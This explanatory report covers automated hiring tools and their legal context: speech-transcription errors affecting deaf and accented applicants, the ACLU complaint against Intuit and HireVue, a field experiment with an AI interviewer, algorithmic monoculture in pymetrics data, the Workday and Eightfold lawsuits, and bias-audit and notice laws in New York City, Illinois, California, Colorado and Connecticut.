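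Software that copies human ratings can match them closely without predicting job performance. HireVue claims in its FAQ that its model predicts better than human evaluators, but only records of later job performance could confirm this. Even those records are incomplete, because employers never learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed. A test can also be valid for most applicants but not for a group whose answers it records inaccurately.

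### From a misheard word to a low score

Suppose an applicant with a strong accent is answering a recorded interview question about how a manager should deal with an employee who is often late. The applicant says, "I would ask her privately why she keeps arriving late." The software transcribes this as "I would ask her probably why she keeps a rival late."

The standard measure of such mistakes is the word error rate:

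word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

Here two words are wrong and one is extra, so the error rate is 3/10, or 30 percent. Omitting "the" three times from a ten-word answer would give the same rate but do little harm. This transcript, however, has lost "privately", the word that showed tact, and its ending makes no sense. A scoring model that receives only the text may treat the answer as unclear and score the applicant low on communication. If the software mistranscribes the applicant's accent in the same way each time, a second attempt will produce a similar score, making the result reliable but invalid.

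HireVue puts Rev.ai's average word error rate in English below 10 percent, comparable to the 5 to 10 percent it gives for human transcribers. The average can be this low even if the rate is far higher for a small group. If the rate is 8 percent for 98 applicants and 50 percent for two, the average is still 8.8 percent.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), in a *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), cites a 2024 study by Robin Zhao and colleagues in which several speech-recognition systems got about half the words spoken by deaf and hard-of-hearing people wrong. The systems performed ten times worse for them than for other people.

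Speech recognition accuracy varies widely between individuals. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), researchers had deaf participants speak to Amazon's Alexa. Half had no recognition errors, two had an error rate of 100 percent, and the rest ranged from 0.61 to 30.91 percent. Requests to a voice assistant are usually short, so these results may be better than the same people would get in an interview. One cause of the errors is that developers train most commercial systems on fluent speech from people without disabilities, according to *EvolveCaptions* (2025). The systems then struggle with speech that differs from it in rhythm, articulation and intonation.

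The ACLU also cites a 2020 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, who tested five commercial speech recognition systems and found average error rates of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for White speakers. Those systems are now old, and current ones may do better. It is also unclear how much a given error rate lowers an interview score.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

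The ACLU filed its complaint in March 2025 with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC. It accuses HireVue and the financial software company Intuit of discriminating against D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent. The details that follow are her allegations.

D.K. had worked for Intuit during five tax seasons, received a bonus each year and supported a team of about 400 tax associates. Her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion to seasonal manager. In June 2024 Intuit invited her to take an assessment on HireVue's platform. The assessment took about three hours and included a dozen video questions.

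D.K. asked for a human captioner. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in the software, but she found no such option and relied on less accurate automatic captions from her browser. Intuit rejected her in August. An email in September advised her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

The complaint argues that HireVue's software probably mistranscribed D.K.'s speech and scored her lower as a result. It also describes an earlier failure at Intuit, where software that checked how closely staff followed their scripts on customer calls marked her down because it misrecognized her words. Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat.

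Intuit and HireVue both told HR Dive that the complaint was entirely without merit. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

If Friedman is right, the argument about transcription and scoring fails in D.K.'s case, even if it accurately describes the risk to others. The complaint gives no score for her. D.K. inferred from the email's return address and generic wording that software had written the feedback. The captioning claim would survive because it concerns whether she could follow the questions, not who or what judged her answers.

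Public Justice, one of the organizations representing her, lists no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, and no ruling or settlement had become public by early December 2026. The agency investigates complaints like this and may try to negotiate a settlement, a step called conciliation. It may then issue a letter that allows the person to sue, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*.

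### Asking for an accommodation

An accommodation is a change to a job or application process that gives a disabled person a fair chance. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to provide reasonable accommodations unless doing so would cause undue hardship. Examples include human captioning, extra time, written answers or a conversation with a person instead of a recorded interview.

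Applicants usually have to ask for accommodations, which requires knowing what the test involves. According to the ACLU, Intuit's invitation mentioned timed video, essay and multiple-choice questions but not accommodations, and its only contact address was for technical support. D.K. knew what to request because she had worked at Intuit for years and had already warned its accessibility team about HireVue. She still did not ask to skip the video interview, fearing this would hurt her chances.

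An outside applicant knows much less. Someone with a hand tremor who plays the balloon game cannot tell whether the software measures only the number of pumps or also their speed. If speed counts, it might be reasonable to request an untimed version, but the applicant would not know to ask. Asking would also reveal a disability to the employer before it has made a decision.

The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from requiring medical examinations before a conditional job offer, and a test may count as one even if it is sold as something else. Emotify, a test sold by Criteria Corporation, measures "emotional intelligence" by having applicants match facial expressions to emotions. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California's civil rights agency to investigate Emotify, alleging that it closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism. The ACLU's announcement includes no response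 from Criteria.

In 2024, the ACLU made similar accusations against the consulting firm Aon over its personality test ADEPT-15 and its game-like test gridChallenge. *In re Aon Consulting FTC Act complaint* (2024) says the ACLU also filed charges with the EEOC on behalf of an autistic applicant who had encountered both tests. Aon told Legal Dive that its tools are intended to be fair to everyone.

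The EEOC used to advise employers to tell applicants what a test measures and how to request an accommodation. It withdrew its guidance on AI and discrimination in 2025, as HR Dive reported, but discrimination law still applies.

### A large experiment with an AI interviewer

The strongest evidence in favour of automated interviews comes from Jabarian and Henkel, who worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for American and European clients. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to three groups. It assigned 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose between the two.

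The AI identified itself as an AI at the start of the call and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
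| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

All three differences are far too large to be due to chance. Most recruiters had expected the AI to do no better than they did, and nearly half had predicted lower retention. The extra offers do not appear to have gone to weaker workers. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60 percent of the AI group and 57 percent of the human group were still employed after a month. In a later version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

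A likely reason is that the AI was more thorough, covering a median of nine topics per interview compared with five for the recruiters. But recruiters evaluated the interviews they had conducted, while AI interviews went to a recruiter who had not taken part. Some of the gain may therefore come from separating interviewing from evaluation, which a company could do without AI.

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78 percent picked the AI. Convenience probably explains part of this, since the AI could call at any time, including right after the invitation. Applicants who chose it had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a person. In a follow-up survey, 3.3 percent of respondents in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0 percent in the human group, but only 14 percent of the people invited completed the survey.

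Five percent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7 percent of interviews had technical problems. The study is limited to one recruiting company, one country and one type of job, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position with the company after the study ended.

Most applicants were between 20 and 30, and the jobs were entry-level positions that required fluent English. The experiment did not test how the AI handled deaf applicants, people with speech disabilities or people whose accents it had difficulty processing. The AI could worsen results for all of these groups even though it improved average results.

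The study also did not test automated scoring. The recruiters had both the recording and the transcript, so they could listen again when the text made no sense. An applicant scored from the transcript alone has that protection only if someone decides to play the recording.

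## When one vendor screens for many employers

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and none of their decisions depends on another's. All ten will reject someone who applies to every one of them in about one case in 1,024 (one half multiplied by itself ten times). If they all use the same score and the same cut-off, all ten will reject that person half the time. Each employer still rejects half of its applicants, so none would notice a difference in its own records.

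Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. It is likely in hiring because a few software vendors serve many large employers. Bommasani and colleagues cite a figure that more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's algorithms by May 2023.

Real hiring falls between the two extremes, partly because of software and partly because some applicants are weaker than others and would do badly even with ten separate recruiters. In this invented example, half of the "mixed applicants" have a 30 percent chance of rejection at each employer and half have a 70 percent chance, while the employers still decide separately.

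| Rejected by every employer after | 1 application | 4 applications | 10 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions, equal applicants | 50% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Separate decisions, mixed applicants | 50% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| One shared score | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Even without shared software, differences between applicants make rejection by all ten employers about 14 times as common. Anyone who attributes a high rate of rejection by every employer to monoculture has to rule out this simpler explanation.

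### Why sharing a good ranking can backfire

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan model the problem formally in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Firms take turns in random order, and each hires the top remaining candidate on either a shared vendor's ranking or its own, less accurate one. If the first two firms both use the vendor's ranking, the second always gets that ranking's second choice, but a firm with its own ranking often gets its own first choice because the earlier firm hired someone else. Firms can therefore make weaker hires when they all use the vendor's ranking than when each uses its own.

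*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) counters that the damage is greatest when every firm naively interviews the top scorers and so competes for the same few people. In its model, results improve drastically when firms anticipate this crowding and choose whom to interview accordingly. Real recruiters could do this only if they knew which rivals used the same score.

Employers may not escape the problem by choosing different products. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that shared components are enough to make outcomes more alike, and language models are an obvious example of such a component. Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), simulated hiring by firms that used the same model, different models from one company, or models picked at random. They found that different language models tend to give the same answers, including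 the same wrong ones.

Part of the agreement between models comes from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compares ten model families and reports that post-training made models agree more about which applicants were good. Post-training also increased the share of applicants whom every model rejected, widened the demographic gaps in that share, and was associated with fewer callbacks for older applicants. Kline and colleagues found that discrimination varies between employers, so a person whom one company treats unfairly can do better at the next. Models with the same bias would remove that second chance. The evidence on post-training comes from experiments with models, not from employers' records.

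### How far scores agree in practice

The best evidence from software in use is the pymetrics data, which cover 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received "do not recommend" from all four. If the four decisions were independent, that would happen about 3 percent of the time at the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were rejected by all ten. The 3 percent figure is only a rough guide because some positions are stricter than others. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also calculated a baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, and the share of applicants rejected everywhere was significantly higher than that baseline.

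Identical models explain little of this. Pymetrics used 42 models at more than one company, but very few people applied to two companies that shared a model. A more likely cause is that applicants could take the games only once every 330 days. Each new employer's model used the same results, so a poor performance could count against someone for most of a year.

To see whether ordinary hiring shows the same pattern, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed Kline and colleagues' experiment with fictitious résumés. In that experiment, the rate of rejection by every employer closely matched what independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be distinctive to centralized software. However, Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability, so some of the people whom pymetrics rejected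 everywhere may have suited none of the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether game scores predict job performance, so they cannot tell whether the repeated rejections were sound or mistaken.

At the researchers' request, pymetrics also ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so nobody was rejected by all of them. A recommendation meant only that a recruiter might read the application. But nobody applies for every job. When the researchers limited the simulation to positions connected to those a person had actually sought, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1 percent. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

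A vendor's overall figures can also hide disparities at individual employers. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6 percent of positions showed a significant disparity against Black applicants, and 5.3 percent showed one against Asian applicants. The positions with a disparity against Black applicants received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. About 60 percent of applicants had not stated their race, so the true number of affected positions may be higher.

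### Mobley v. Workday and the liability of vendors

Mobley v. Workday is the main test of whether a vendor can be liable for the effects of its scores. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform and was rejected every time. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Workday denies the allegations.

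Federal discrimination law applies to employers, employment agencies and the agents of employers. Workday argued that a software vendor is none of these. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley file a new one, according to the Clearinghouse case history *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The EEOC then filed a brief supporting Mobley.

In July 2024 Lin ruled that the case could go ahead on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent. She reasoned that an employer makes an outside company its agent by handing it a traditional task such as rejecting applicants, and that the law covers agents whether they do the task with people or with software. At the hearing she had described a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they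 would not know about it, so it seemed that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

Lin limited the theory with the example of a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet program and discards everyone over 40, the program's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

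The judge dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency because Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is different from intending them. She allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed.

Taking the allegations as true, Lin found it plausible that software had rejected Mobley for something other than his qualifications. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests automation, but a knock-out question written by the employer could also have triggered it. If so, Workday's software was applying the employer's rule, as the spreadsheet would, and by Lin's reasoning Workday would not be liable as an agent.

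### From one applicant to thousands

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go forward provisionally as a collective action, a lawsuit that people join by signing up. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". The phrase applies when Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened an application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and it either reached the employer or led to automatic rejection.

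The only immediate effect was that the other applicants would receive notice of the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the standard Mobley had to meet as a low bar.

Workday objected that it makes no recommendations and that the group therefore had no members. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that a "low" label could count as a denied recommendation, but left open whether a "good" label would too.

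Workday also argued that customers choose whether to turn on its AI and that applicants differ in their qualifications. Lin answered that the central question, whether the system disadvantages people over 40, is the same for everyone it scored. An unqualified applicant could still belong to the group, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Qualifications might matter later, when the court considered damages.

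The group could have been very large. Workday told the court that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected using its software in the period, a figure that includes rejections in which its AI played no part. In July 2025 Lin added applicants scored by HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024. In December she approved a plan for notifying people, and more than 15,000 have joined.

### The 2026 rulings

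Mobley then asked to add three plaintiffs and several new claims, including sex discrimination and violations of California law. In January 2026 Lin remarked that the evidence indicated his lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A judge must be satisfied with a class's lawyers before certifying the class. In March Lin ruled on Workday's challenge to the enlarged complaint, and the effect was "not much, carry on", according to Bussing in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

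In a more important ruling on 22 June, Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination law did not apply to the case, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs, runs and controls its screening tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she treated Workday as directly liable for its own conduct as an agent, whether or not its customers are liable. Applicants in other states may therefore be able to use California law against a California vendor.

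Lin also let one plaintiff pursue a claim that the tools had screened her out because of asthma and a history of cancer, as HR Dive reported. The theory is that software can infer illness from medical leave or from gaps in employment that look like time spent on treatment and recovery. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had never asked permission to add it.

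The age claim faces a separate legal risk. Workday contends that federal age law allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by applicants, and it cited rulings from two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country. Lin rejected the argument and in July refused to let Workday appeal immediately. A higher court could still reverse her after the case ends. If it did, the plaintiffs' separate age claim under California law might become more important.

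### Access to the vendor's data

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to know how the software scored people from different groups. They asked for Workday's customers' applicant data and the results of Workday's own bias tests, but in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order the company to hand over either, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

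Workday stores the applicant data on its systems, but its contracts generally bar it from looking at them except under a court order. A year earlier, when the issue was how to notify people, Lin had thought this exception would probably give Workday the access it needed. Beeler held that the exception did not give Workday legal control of the data, because Workday could not demand them from its customers whenever it wished. The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed customers, some of whom told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to reach an agreement.

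Attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protects the bias tests. Workday said that its lawyers had selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice and not for any business purpose, and that it had not given the results to a regulator. It had mentioned the testing in a public fact sheet, but Beeler ruled that this did not waive the privilege. A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests for bias and keep the results secret. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues, in a law firm article aimed at companies, recommend that firms using AI in hiring put their lawyers in charge of bias testing.

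The plaintiffs did win access to reports that Workday had prepared for the government on its own workforce. Because Workday uses the same tools on its own applicants, the reports may show what it knew about possible disparities, but they are a poor substitute for applicant scores.

### The dispute over class certification

By September 2026 the plaintiffs had asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Unlike a collective, a class can include people who never signed up. The proposed classes are nationwide and allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. They challenge Candidate Skills Match and two HiredScore features: Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for new openings.

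The plaintiffs' basic argument for suing as a group is that Workday's AI is a single policy whose overall effect can be proved with statistics. Lin accepted this argument provisionally in 2025. On this view, it doesn't matter if some employers' results show no disparity, and it doesn't matter that a recruiter makes the final decision if the software has already put some applicants at a disadvantage. On the first point, Lin cited a case about promotions at Costco. The company wanted each region analysed separately, but the court preferred a national analysis because the promotion practices came from the company's leadership.

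Workday answered on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the classes and one asking Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its arguments:

- Two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the collective, "there is no evidence" that the AI features scored them at all.
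- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained in the case contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The lack of an age analysis in the expert evidence looks most damaging to the plaintiffs. In 2025 they needed only plausible allegations, but Lin will now look at the evidence, and a disparate impact claim requires proof that the practice caused a disparity. When the parties were planning the notices, she had suggested using graduation years as a stand-in for age. The missing analysis does not show that the tools treat older people fairly, since the plaintiffs failed to get the customer data from Workday.

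The argument about separate features is also serious, though Lin could respond by certifying a narrower class for one tool. The comparison between employers is weaker than it sounds. Suppose companies without the software invited 4 percent of older applicants to interview and companies with it invited 2 percent. The software would have halved their chances, yet applicants would report rejection or silence 96 percent of the time without the software and 98 percent with it, a difference that a few applicants' recollections could not reveal.

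Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. If she refuses to let the plaintiffs proceed as a group, they could continue individually, but few could afford the statistical work such a claim requires.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

Another lawsuit seeks to give applicants access to their scores without requiring them to prove discrimination. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, a hiring-software vendor, in a California state court. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from outside their applications and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for each person's likelihood of success. They also allege that employers often discard low scorers' applications before anyone reads them. Eightfold told Reuters that its platform relies on data that candidates share or customers provide,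 and that it does not scrape social media.

The plaintiffs argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for covering credit files and background checks. The law applies to information about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a consumer reporting agency supplies for decisions about credit, insurance or employment. Before obtaining such a report, an employer must tell the applicant and get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, it must provide a copy and a summary of the applicant's rights. The agency must follow reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate and investigate any information the applicant disputes.

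For an applicant rejected by many employers, this could be more useful than a discrimination claim. Someone whose profile wrongly lists two years of experience instead of twelve could correct the mistake at its source, before it affected the next application. A score is harder to dispute, because a prediction of success is not plainly true or false. The law also lets an agency withhold "risk scores or predictors" when a person asks for their file, so an applicant might see the score only in the copy the employer must provide before rejecting them.

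The central legal question is whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency or merely sells software. In 2019 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the mortgage company Fannie Mae was not such an agency when it licensed a program that lenders used to evaluate borrowers. The court reasoned that Fannie Mae only supplied the tool and the lenders did the evaluating. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2024 that algorithmic scores for hiring could be consumer reports, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025.

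Much may therefore depend on where Eightfold's data come from. If it assembles its own information about applicants, it resembles a background-check company. If it only processes what applicants and employers give it, it is closer to Fannie Mae.

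## Hiring laws: bias audits, notices and liability

The people suing Workday and Eightfold rely mostly on general statutes that are decades old. Since 2021, New York City and several states have written rules specifically for hiring software, using three legal tools. Compulsory audits require employers to measure how their software treats different groups. Notices tell applicants that software will help decide their application. Liability for discriminatory results lets rejected applicants or government agencies take legal action against the employer, and sometimes the vendor.

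### New York City's compulsory audit

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants in advance that it uses the tool. It must also explain how to request an alternative process, but it has to provide one only if another law requires it, for example for an applicant with a disability. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

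The auditor compares applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. Dividing each rate by the highest group's rate gives the impact ratios. Here is an invented audit of a tool that screened 2,000 applicants for warehouse jobs:

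| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 800 | 400 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 600 | 288 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Black | 400 | 180 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Asian | 200 | 76 | 38% | 0.76 |

The Asian applicants' ratio of 0.76 fails the four-fifths rule of thumb. The Hispanic applicants' rate is two points below the White applicants' rate and passes easily. A two-point gap fails only when the highest group's rate is below 10 percent. The ratio is 0.92 when the rates are 24 and 22 percent, but 0.67 when they are 6 and 4 percent.

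A gap can pass the four-fifths rule and still matter. If two groups of 10,000 applicants have selection rates of 24 and 22 percent, 200 fewer people from the second group get through, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. Under the federal guidelines that contain the rule, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a discrimination suit.

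For tools that give scores, the median is a poor cut-off for measuring bias because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 510 of the men and 490 of the women score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.96. If the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 60 of those are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.67.

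### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Two of the six researchers work for the ACLU, which has filed complaints against several hiring vendors. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that nearly all ratios were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single ratio below 0.8 puts it in the 53 percent.

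Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83 percent of the audits left some people out for this reason. Several left out far more people than they counted. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. If x applicants have no recorded race, the selection rate of any one group lies between two limits:

selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

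In the warehouse example, another 100 applicants might not have stated their race. If all 100 were Black and the tool rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 180/500, or 36 percent, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.90 to 0.72. If the tool accepted them instead, the rate would be 280/500, or 56 percent, and Black applicants would have the highest selection rate of any group.

In audits that reported how many people had missing demographic data, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is extreme because those people are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same demographic make-up as everyone else, the figure would be 28 percent.

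Some audits also reveal little about the employer that posts them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appear to have posted results from the same analyses of HireVue tools. When there is too little real data, an auditor may use test data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores favour no group on average, so they provide no evidence about the real tool.

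### Few audits and little enforcement

Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. No one knows how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool and does not have to announce its decision. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Some employers may have commissioned an audit and kept it private, since they may fear a discrimination suit based on the results more than the maximum fine of $547,500 a year.

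The definition gives employers a lot of control over whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases its decisions 40 percent on a score, 30 percent on experience and 30 percent on education needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and weights the score at 35 percent, experience at 35 percent and education at 30 percent does not.

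Advocates regard this as the law's main defect. Consumer Reports' *New Research* objects that the law essentially lets companies decide whether they are covered. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying influenced both the definition and the omission of age and disability from the audits. The plaintiffs in Mobley v. Workday allege discrimination on both grounds, which a Local Law 144 audit would not have detected.

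DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. It had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

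Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 names came from researchers' lists of companies that had posted audits, so the review could not catch a company that had posted nothing. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consulting firm that conducts these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to create a process for finding violators without a complaint, to research why so few people complain, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

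The city may now be changing its approach. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, took over the department in early 2026, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

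### Notices and liability in four states

Illinois, California, Colorado and Connecticut have not copied New York's public audit. They rely on notices, on discrimination law, or on both.

| Law | Start date | What people are entitled to know or request | Liability for discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | Notice that the employer uses AI | Bans AI use that has a discriminatory effect |
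| California civil-rights rules | 1 October 2025 | No new notice | Apply existing law to automated systems |
| California privacy rules | 1 January 2027 for decision tools | Notice, access to information, a limited opt-out | None |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Notice, explanation of a rejection, correction of data, human review | Existing law, with fault divided between vendor and employer |
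| Connecticut SB 5 | 1 October 2026; notices from 1 October 2027 | Notice before the decision | Existing law; using AI is no defence |

Illinois has the plainest rule against discriminatory results. HB 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act to bar employers from using AI that "has the effect of" subjecting employees to discrimination in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, so a claimant does not have to prove intent. The act also bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must give notice that they use AI for these purposes, although the notice clause mentions only employees. The act does not require an audit or an explanation of a rejection.

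Two California agencies have each issued rules. The civil-rights rules apply existing discrimination law to any computational process that makes or helps to make an employment decision. They treat a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent, much as the court did in Mobley v. Workday. They also state that a reaction-time test may disadvantage people with certain disabilities. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years. The rules do not require bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer tested and how it responded to the results.

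The privacy rules apply only to larger businesses, and only to tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. An employer can avoid them by having a person who understands the output review it alongside other information, with the authority to change the decision. Applicants covered by the rules will receive a notice before the employer uses the tool and can ask how it was used on them. They can sometimes opt out, but an employer may refuse if it offers an appeal to a person, or if the tool only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

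Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. It would have required employers to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a narrower replacement the following month.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires employers to tell people before using software that materially influences a hiring decision. Within 30 days of a rejection, the employer must describe the software's role in plain language and explain how to learn the product's name and the kinds and sources of personal data the software used. The applicant can then correct factual errors, such as a missing licence, but not "opinions, predictions, scores".

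The applicant can also request a review by a trained person who has the authority to override the decision, looks at the underlying evidence and "does not default to the system output". Few hiring laws describe human review so precisely, but the employer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 most violators will have 60 days to fix a problem before facing legal action. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. With enforcement on that scale, Colorado could easily repeat New York's experience.

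The provisions on discrimination may matter more. Applicants can still sue under existing state law, and the court must divide the fault between vendor and employer. A vendor is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for. The act generally voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a vendor cannot use its standard terms to pass the whole risk to its customers. Using software is not a defence, and neither is complying with the notice rules.

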